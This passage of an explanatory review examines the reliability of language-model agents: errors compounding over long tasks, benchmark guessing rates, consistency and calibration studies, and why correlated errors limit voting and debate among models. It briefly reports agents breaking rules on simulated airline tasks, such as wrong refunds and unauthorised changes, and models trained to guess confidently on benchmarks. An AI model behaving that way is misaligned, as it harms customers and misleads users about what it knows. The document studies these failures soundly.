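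When Sinha and colleagues asked models only to look things up, or only to add two numbers, accuracy stayed close to perfect over long runs. The models had trouble keeping a running total while also looking things up.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. The model's input was getting longer, and it also contained more of the model's own wrong answers. To separate these possible causes, Sinha's team replaced the earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

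Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of inserted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer. Self-conditioning would make the risk of failure grow during a task, but Zhao showed that success curves alone are not enough to tell whether the risk grows.

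Making the models bigger solved only half of this problem. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but their accuracy still fell as the history filled with errors. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason before answering solved the other half. Qwen3 models trained this way, with thinking turned on, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue text in the most likely way. The system also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn.

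The experiment tested two wrappers for the same problem. One prompted the model to recheck its previous total on every turn. This helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks filled its context window and accuracy collapsed. It barely helped the thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. The other wrapper showed the model only its most recent turns, much as MAKER does. This worked well because updating a running total doesn't require earlier turns. In this experiment, training made the wrapper unnecessary.

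Sinha's team also looked for self-conditioning in tasks closer to real use, by rereading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that similar behaviour appeared in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. These figures are rough because the team had to judge from the annotations whether an agent was repeating its own mistakes or failing for another reason.

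### One long answer or many short ones

Sinha and colleagues then gave models a list of words in a single turn and searched for the longest list whose total they got right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried, including one with about a trillion weights, could not get beyond six words. With written reasoning, the longest list was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models date from 2025 and have since been replaced. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error in 10,000 steps and could have completed about 98 steps at 99% success.

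Thinking uses extra computation for each answer, as voting does, so Sinha's team compared the two. They gave the 12-billion-weight Gemma3 two words per turn. One version wrote out its reasoning. The other answered directly many times, until it had used as many tokens as the reasoning version, and took a majority vote. Voting did slightly better than a single direct answer, but much worse than written reasoning and worse than a larger model answering directly once.

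Models that answered directly usually failed when they got two words at once, and voting can't correct a model that is usually wrong. Voting also helped very little when the model got one word per turn, a task well within its ability. Every sample in those votes followed the same history, including the same earlier mistakes, so the samples probably tended to go wrong together. MAKER avoided both problems by using easy steps and short, clean prompts. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and they suggest that voting works best on steps the model can already do and in a context free of its past errors. Sinha and colleagues add that repeated sampling has competed well with other methods on mathematics and common-sense questions.

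The experiment is limited because its task, keeping a running total, is one any spreadsheet can do, and its scoring gave no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake. Sinha's team describe success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Thinking also belongs partly to both approaches, because the model learns to do it in training but uses extra computation for it in every answer. It counts here as an improvement to the model because a developer doesn't have to design anything around it. Reinforcement learning may also be able to build the gains from voting into the model.

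### Training a model not to guess

Training can also change what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The figures below come from the benchmark's page and two of the company's articles from autumn 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

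| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | not stated | 8% |

Models of broadly similar ability differ greatly in how often they guess, and LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, guesses far less than most of the leading models. How often a model guesses is evidently a separate trait from how much it knows.

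Developers have also quickly reduced how often models guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts the rate at 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, whose share of correct answers also rose by four points. So OpenAI did not lower the rate by making the model refuse questions it would have got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google reduced hallucinations further in Gemini 4 Argon, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's overall gain to this reduction.

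Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes the habit of guessing to how most benchmarks are graded. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to attempt every question. The company's own net score adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for a refusal. A guess with probability p of being right earns an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half.

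A low guessing rate doesn't by itself mean few false answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so Fable must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so it guesses about as often as the OpenAI models. A model that knew only 20% of the answers and guessed on 8% of the rest would be wrong on about 6% of all questions, half as many as Fable, but it would be far less useful.

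Newer models can also get worse in some respects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index but made no progress on its index of coding agents. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the coding index, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers more often on one of the tests. Astra's guessing rate of 59% can't be compared with its 51% in September, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on users' reactions, but it describes a failure that a general score could easily miss.

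### Whether better models become reliable by themselves

Rabanser and colleagues tested that idea most directly by comparing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model on GAIA, with 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, and on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

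They ran every task five times under normal conditions. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made a fifth of tool calls or similar operations fail, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They used another language model to check the records of the runs for broken rules. From this data they calculated twelve measures in four groups.

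| Group | What the measures cover | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions and similar cost on each run | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, formats change or instructions are reworded | Already near the maximum for tools and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Match between confidence and success rate, higher confidence on successes than on failures, and a combined score | Clear gains on the first; mixed results on the second |
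| Safety | Share of runs with no broken rules, and severity of the breaches | Fewer breaches |

The overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can behave consistently more easily on τ-bench's airline tasks because these allow only a limited set of actions, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

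Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. On GAIA, the computation they used for the same question also varied widely. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though the two groups differed less in reliability than in accuracy. Rabanser's team suggest that larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones because they can solve a task in more ways.

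Rewording instructions caused more trouble than tool failures. Most models recovered well from errors and timeouts, but some lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. The newest models mostly handled rewording well on τ-bench. Where this weakness remains, drawing several samples from one prompt could fail to reveal it, because every sample would start from the same wording.

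The safety results give more support to improving the model. The newest models broke far fewer rules, such as those requiring them to check a customer's identity or refuse unauthorised changes. The most common breach in every model was a wrong charge or refund. Severe breaches were rare, but Rabanser's team leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time can still do serious damage in the remaining 1%.

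### Confidence and consistency

Calibration and discrimination are the two main measures of predictability, and they are easy to confuse. A well-calibrated model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks where it reports 70% confidence. A model that discriminates well reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which tasks it failed.

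Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but most models remained badly overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed about the same and got worse in some recent models. This matters for wrappers because a rule for abstention needs a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. Rabanser's team tested the effect of dropping the answers agents were least confident about. On GAIA, most models became modestly more accurate. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 improved, and for most of the others the result was no better than dropping answers at random. A wrapper could instead use disagreement between samples as its signal, but the study did not test this.

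The finding about consistency depends partly on the measure used. Each task's outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures in five runs give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Suppose an old model always fails a task and a new one solves it four times in five. The new model is much better for the user, but the task's consistency score drops from 1 to 0.36. As models improve, some tasks go from never solved to sometimes solved while others go from sometimes to always solved, and these changes can cancel out in the average score. Even so, agents that could solve a task often failed it on some of the five runs.

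The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Two benchmarks are a small sample of what agents do, and one of them had only 26 usable tasks. Each benchmark used a single wrapper, so the results describe the model and wrapper together and could differ with another wrapper. Temperature zero removes one source of variation, so agents that need a higher temperature for their best accuracy may be less consistent than the reported figures. The model that judged safety can make mistakes. Bad answer keys can also make an agent look unreliable. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of airline tasks with the corrected one, calibration was much better on the corrected tasks, because a faulty key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. The newest models in the study are now at least a generation old.

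### When accuracy is high enough

In an appendix, Rabanser's team answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They agree that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. But they say current models are far from that point on realistic tasks and will probably remain so, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until then, they argue, companies also need to know whether a model fails on the same tasks each time, which accuracy doesn't show. A company can keep a model away from tasks it always fails, but can't avoid failures that change from run to run.

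The objection is stronger than this reply allows, because high accuracy starts to make a model consistent well before it reaches 100%. At 90% accuracy, the chance of five successes in a row was 59% with scattered errors and 90% with fixed errors. At 99% accuracy, the chances are 95% and 99%. If a company has a fixed job, such as reading one kind of invoice, a new model may reach this level and make the difference between scattered and fixed errors hardly matter. The difference will keep mattering to companies that give each new model harder work, because harder work lowers accuracy again. Rabanser and colleagues are right about benchmarks, which are designed to get harder, but much ordinary work does not get harder over time.

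Replacing the model also creates testing work that a higher average score doesn't reflect. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability holds only for the exact system that produced it, so a company that changes the model or a wrapper must retest whatever the change affects. They also describe a failure that begins outside the model, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. A better model might notice an old date on the document, but if the document has no date, the company has to fix its records.

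## Whether models' errors differ enough for voting to remove them

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. The first has an 80% chance of being right on each question, so taking a majority vote over many of its answers can bring it close to 100%. The second is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the others, so voting leaves it at 80%. Adding other models to the vote could help with the second model's errors, but only if they get different questions wrong.

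### Bias and variance

Statisticians split error into bias and variance. Bias is how far a model's average answer lies from the truth, and variance is how much single answers scatter around that average. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a model that is right with probability p has an average of p and a bias of 1 − p. Its variance is p(1 − p). The squared bias and the variance add up to the error rate:

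(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

The first model's 20% error rate consists of 4 points of squared bias and 16 points of variance. The second model's errors are all bias because it gives the same wrong answer every time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how averaging a model's answers affects bias and variance. They drew 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to every question in GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so the average of ten answers had about a tenth of the variance of a single answer. Bias did not change. Statistical theory predicts both results.

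Averaging leaves the first model at 0.8 on every question, with its small bias intact. Majority voting makes the answer the model tends to give nearly certain, whether that is a right answer it gives 80% of the time or a particular wrong one.

Voting may help more on long tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Making the models larger reduced this share on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. They also note that an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again, so it can't always take several samples before committing to an action.

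### How many votes a panel is worth

Taking more samples from a model can't remove its strong biases, but a second model may have different ones. To measure how much the two models' errors differ, researchers mark each model right or wrong on every question and calculate the correlation between the two records. The correlation is 0 if knowing which questions one model gets wrong doesn't help predict which the other gets wrong, and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions.

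If n voters have equal variance and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one voter. For independent voters it would be 1/n. The correlated group therefore carries as much information as a smaller number of independent votes:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Errors in samples from the first 80% model have a correlation of 0, so each sample counts as a separate vote. The correlation is 1 for the second model, so all its samples together count as only one vote.

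*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, and five models already provide nearly two.

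Kohli also simulated how accurate each vote would have been if the models had kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently. The table covers the main test (MNLI), a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), a test of choosing between two explanations (AlphaNLI) and a test of choosing the better of two responses (RewardBench).

| Test | Effective votes | Best single model | Vote of nine | Vote if errors were independent |
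|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Voting among the nine models never clearly beat the best one. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (about 0.39) than between models from the same company (about 0.44), and the three most correlated pairs of models each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

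Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the majority of annotators. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and this ambiguity doesn't arise in RewardBench, which has fixed answers. By the same formula, groups of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. More important limits are that many of the nine models are now old and that a developer can pick out the best model only after grading them all on questions with known answers.

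The effective number of votes measures information, and it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a vote. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated that accuracy for a simple model of yes-or-no questions. They gave each language model a hidden score on every question, made up partly of a difficulty common to all the models and partly of chance, and counted an error whenever the score fell below a threshold. If each model errs with probability q and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited number of models approaches

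Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With q at 20%, the error rate can't fall below 3% when ρ is 0.2, 12% when it is 0.5, or 17% when it is 0.8. The correlation between hidden scores is usually higher than the correlation between right-or-wrong records, so the two are not interchangeable.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

When a question has several wrong answers, voting can still pick the right one even if many models err, as long as their errors are spread across the wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It used the records of two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options, and the other covered 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options.

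When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On the second leaderboard they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim's team controlled for company and architecture. If this pattern continues, voting will correct fewer errors as models improve, both because the models will make fewer errors and because they will have more of the remaining ones in common.

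Faulty answer keys may explain some of this agreement. When the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are counted as making the same error, and such questions make up a growing share of the counted errors as models improve. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain all the agreement, because it was also above chance for nearly every pair of weaker models.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, examined how these shared errors affect a vote. They gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, without internet access. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

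The vote did better than a typical model in the group, since the 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy. But 15 independent voters of that quality would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors must have lowered the vote's accuracy a great deal. Some of these errors came from the questions themselves. Several of the hardest asked about a document that the prompt did not include, which voting could not supply, or about a recent court ruling that the models had probably never seen.

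At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique's team take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers and a vote fails to recover them. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. The models were much better than random guessers, but a lucky guess by a weak model still counts towards the 98.4%, and no method of choosing among the answers could reliably tell a lucky guess from knowledge.

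### The co-failure ceiling

The limit on choosing among one model's answers also holds for a group of models. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions that every model in the group gets wrong, so a vote or any other method of choosing among their answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. So does a router, which uses only the question to choose which model answers it.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this ceiling for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a co-failure rate of 5.2%, so the ceiling was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a vote or router could gain at most 11.2 points. With only 17 such problems, the true co-failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

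Multiple-choice questions make the ceiling look higher than it is for open questions, as the comparison with random guessers suggests. On each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked the models to write their own answers. Every model failed on 10 of the 79, or 12.7%.

A high ceiling doesn't guarantee a gain, because something still has to find the right answer. Chen trained several routers on a set of 15 models, the best of which scored about 90%. The best router achieved only 9% of the possible gain, which could have been chance. Another language model, asked to act as the router, sent every question to the same model. The wording of a question seems to contain little information about which model will get it right. A verifier might do better because it can read the answers.

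The ceiling doesn't apply to systems that vote on parts of an answer, as MAKER does. The chemical-hazard system of Tunctürk and colleagues votes on each hazard code separately. If three models each leave out a different code, all three lists are wrong but the voted list is right.

### Why comparing models in pairs is not enough

Developers usually measure the diversity of a group of models by calculating the average correlation between pairs. Chen shows that this average isn't enough to determine the co-failure rate of three or more models. To see why, suppose two groups of three models, A, B and C, each answer four yes-or-no questions. The table lists the models that get each question wrong.

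| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | none | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| Group 2 | A, B and C | A | B | C |

In both groups, every model is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on one. Independent errors would produce exactly this overlap, so the correlation is 0 and the formula gives each group three full votes. But the co-failure rate is 0 in Group 1 and 25% in Group 2. Yet the majority vote is more accurate in Group 2, where it is right on three questions, than in Group 1, where it is right on only one. The pairwise correlation therefore determines neither the ceiling nor the accuracy of the vote.

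In large groups, the average correlation between models' errors tends to understate how often all the models fail together. Suppose 5% of questions defeat every model, and on the rest each model errs independently 20% of the time. Two models fail together on 8.8% of questions, three on 5.8% and ten on 5.0%. The correlation between any two is just 0.17, but adding models will never bring the rate of joint failure below 5%. A statistical model that spreads the same correlation smoothly over all questions would wrongly predict that joint failures disappear as the group grows.

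Chen found this pattern in the mathematics results. A statistical model of the kind Turkmen's team used, fitted to the measured correlations, predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on 2.1% of problems. The actual rate was about two and a half times as high. The prediction was accurate for pairs of models but became steadily worse as the groups grew. Competitive programming problems gave a similar result, though with only 18 models and five joint failures.

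A developer should therefore run every candidate model on a few hundred questions with known answers and directly count the questions that all of them get wrong. The share of remaining questions estimates the highest accuracy that a vote or a router could reach. If that is only slightly above the best model's score, neither method can improve much on that model.

### When voting between models helps

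Voting between models works best when the models' consistent errors occur on different inputs. In the chemical-hazard test, the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed in all ten runs on three of the seven substances that have several hazard codes. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on a different substance, and GPT-5-mini on none. At least two of the three models were therefore usually right on each substance, and the vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. The lack of overlap is weak evidence that the models err independently, because with only seven substances, Gemini's failure would by chance be on one that Qwen got right four times in seven.

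The one failure that the vote did not correct came from the voting rule. A server error prevented Gemini from answering. With two answers left, the rule kept a hazard code only if it appeared in both, so it dropped a code that was missing from one. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that developers should test the voting rule like any other component, including what it does when a model is unavailable. They also suggest passing a case to a person when the models disagree, though that person could also make mistakes.

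Voters should also be about equally accurate. Suppose three models err independently and are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time. Their majority is right 86.8% of the time. This is less often than the best model alone, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote it. Chen found the same effect in every possible trio from a set of 15 models. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate than the best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones.

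The result changed when Chen compared models of similar accuracy. Six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% had an average correlation of 0.42 between their errors, while repeated samples from the best model had a correlation of 0.80. With three answers each, the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average than the repeated samples and did better in all 60 splits of the data. By the formula for effective votes, three answers are worth about 1.6 votes at a correlation of 0.42 and 1.2 at 0.80. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

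### Weighting the votes

A system can give more weight to the votes of more accurate models. For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a model with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so it takes three of the weaker models to outvote the stronger one.

Weighting judges' votes by accuracy corrects for differences in accuracy but not for shared errors. When Kohli weighted the nine judges this way, the vote on the main test rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. A second method needs no answer key because it estimates each judge's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. It lowered the result to 70.7%. Judges that share a mistake agree with one another, so the method can overestimate their accuracy.

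Across the four tests, the more stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation between the judges. A method that also used those correlations recovered 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the result is limited by the votes themselves, not by how they are combined. When nearly all the judges make the same mistake, a weighted vote can correct it only if the few that disagree outweigh the rest, and a judge's overall accuracy doesn't show when they should.

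### Choosing models that differ

A developer can also choose which models vote. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models err independently, the best group of a given size is simply the most accurate models. If their errors are correlated, a less accurate model may add more to the group than a more accurate one. Their method builds the group one model at a time, always adding the model whose answers provide the most information about the right answer beyond what the models already chosen provide. On medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, these groups consistently beat groups chosen by accuracy under the same limit on model calls. The method needs a set of questions with known answers, and the researchers turned every test question into a choice between true and false.

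Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose diverse models without an answer key. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file-compression program, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two replies compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. Tieman and Markou then adjusted this measure of similarity for length and the mix of characters, so that it depended on how the replies were put together.

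Pairs of models that differed more on this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five and selected the 200 most diverse. In a majority vote, which gave an answer only when at least three models agreed, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right ones per 100 questions. Other groups of equally accurate models gave 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right.

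Removing one wrong answer in ten without using more models is a small but real gain over other groups, though not over the best single model. Stricter voting didn't increase the gain. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they did answer. Tieman and Markou suggest that the benefit is small partly because the models, which came from 20 providers, are so alike.

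Choosing models from different families can reduce correlation and still barely reduce the number of shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the answer is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

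Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett's team tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using a simple trained classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A system that relies on two models agreeing may therefore gain more from using more accurate models than from using models from different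 families.

### The claim of a 14,700-fold gain

*The Six Sigma Agent* reports a much larger benefit from voting than any of these studies. A single GPT-4o-mini made 50,000 errors per million small business tasks, such as extracting a figure from an invoice. The voting system, which uses a mix of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, made 3.4 per million, or 14,700 times fewer. It starts with five answers and adds more, up to 13, when the vote is close.

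The calculation behind the system assumes that errors in separate calls are independent, that every call is more likely to be right than wrong, and that calls that go wrong rarely give the same wrong answer. If all three assumptions hold and each call errs 5% of the time, a majority vote of five calls is wrong on at most 0.116% of tasks, and a majority vote of 13 is wrong on about one in a million. The second assumption is reasonable for simple tasks. The other two conflict with most of the evidence from comparisons of different models, and even MAKER's very simple steps produced more shared errors than independence predicts.

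*The Six Sigma Agent* also has a formula for correlated errors. It assumes that a share ρ of the time all the agents succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they err independently. The error rate is then

(1 − ρ) × (error rate of an independent vote) + ρ × (error rate of one agent).

The reported correlation between different model families is 0.08, far lower than in Kohli's or Chen's tests. Even so, the second term alone, which multiplies this correlation by a single agent's 5% error rate, is 0.4%. This is 4,000 errors per million, about 12 times fewer than a single agent makes. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, there would be about two and a half times fewer errors than a single agent makes.

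The paper gives about 0.99 as the highest correlation at which a group of 11 agents would meet the target. This must be a mistake, because by the same formula 11 agents would miss the target even with no correlation, and 13 would meet it only if the correlation were below about 0.00005.

Adding agents only after a close vote also misses errors when nearly all the first agents give the same wrong answer. If errors are independent, at least four of the first five agents will be wrong on about 30 tasks per million. If those four give the same wrong answer, the vote isn't close and the system accepts it immediately. The system can therefore reach 3.4 errors per million only if agents that are wrong on the same task almost always give different answers. The paper acknowledges that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

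A 12-fold reduction would still be valuable to a company that processes invoices. Most of it would come from the first few votes. At a correlation of 0.08, the formula gives an error rate of 0.51% for five agents and 0.40% for 13.

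## Whether discussion between models adds anything to a vote

A majority vote uses only the models' final answers, not their reasoning. If four models make the same mistake in a calculation and a fifth solves the problem correctly, the vote returns the wrong answer. In multi-agent debate, the models read one another's solutions before they vote, so the four could notice their mistake and change their answers. But the fifth could also switch to the majority's wrong answer. Debate therefore improves on a vote only if more models switch from wrong answers to right ones than from right to wrong.

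### How a debate works

Du and colleagues described this debate procedure in 2023. It uses several copies of one model, usually called agents. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning. The system then puts all the answers into each agent's prompt and asks for a revised answer. It repeats this for a set number of rounds, or until the agents agree, and usually takes a majority vote on the last answers. According to the survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), the agents converged on a shared answer, and debate did better than asking a model to correct itself.

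Some systems replace the final vote with a consensus rule, which ends the discussion once enough agents accept one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules using three copies of Llama 3 8B with different expert roles. Voting scored 13.2 points higher on average across three reasoning tests, though nearly all of that gain came from two of them. Consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tests. One voting rule, which let agents approve as many answers as they liked, failed to reach a decision 59% of the time because the agents often approved everything.

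Debate usually beats a single answer, but that doesn't show that the discussion helped. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback once. Both were then more accurate than a single model answering alone in 19 of 21 settings, but both beat a model that had reflected on its own answer in only 9. A larger model that judged the exchange beat self-reflection in 20 settings, but it had the advantage of reading two other models' work.

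### How much the first vote contributes

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of discussion. They had five copies of a small open-weight model answer questions from seven benchmarks, then took one majority vote on the first answers and another after the copies had debated. The table gives average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' responses.

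| Model | Single answer | Vote on first answers | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the gap between the first vote and two rounds of debate came entirely from arithmetic problems, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, both averaged about 73%. Llama's first vote still beat debate by 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored about the same with either method on the two tests used for it.

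Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which each agent has an urn containing balls for every possible answer. The chance that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the balls. After each round, the agent adds one ball for each answer it read, including its own.

Suppose five agents each start with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. On average, three of the five first answers will be right, so each urn will end up with nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. If four agents happen to answer correctly, the share rises to 67%, and if only two do, it falls to 53%. In general, an urn of A balls with a share p for the right answer, updated with N answers that are each right with probability p, has an expected share of

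(Ap + Np) / (A + N) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. In this model, discussion moves individual debates towards or away from the truth, but it doesn't change the average agent's accuracy.

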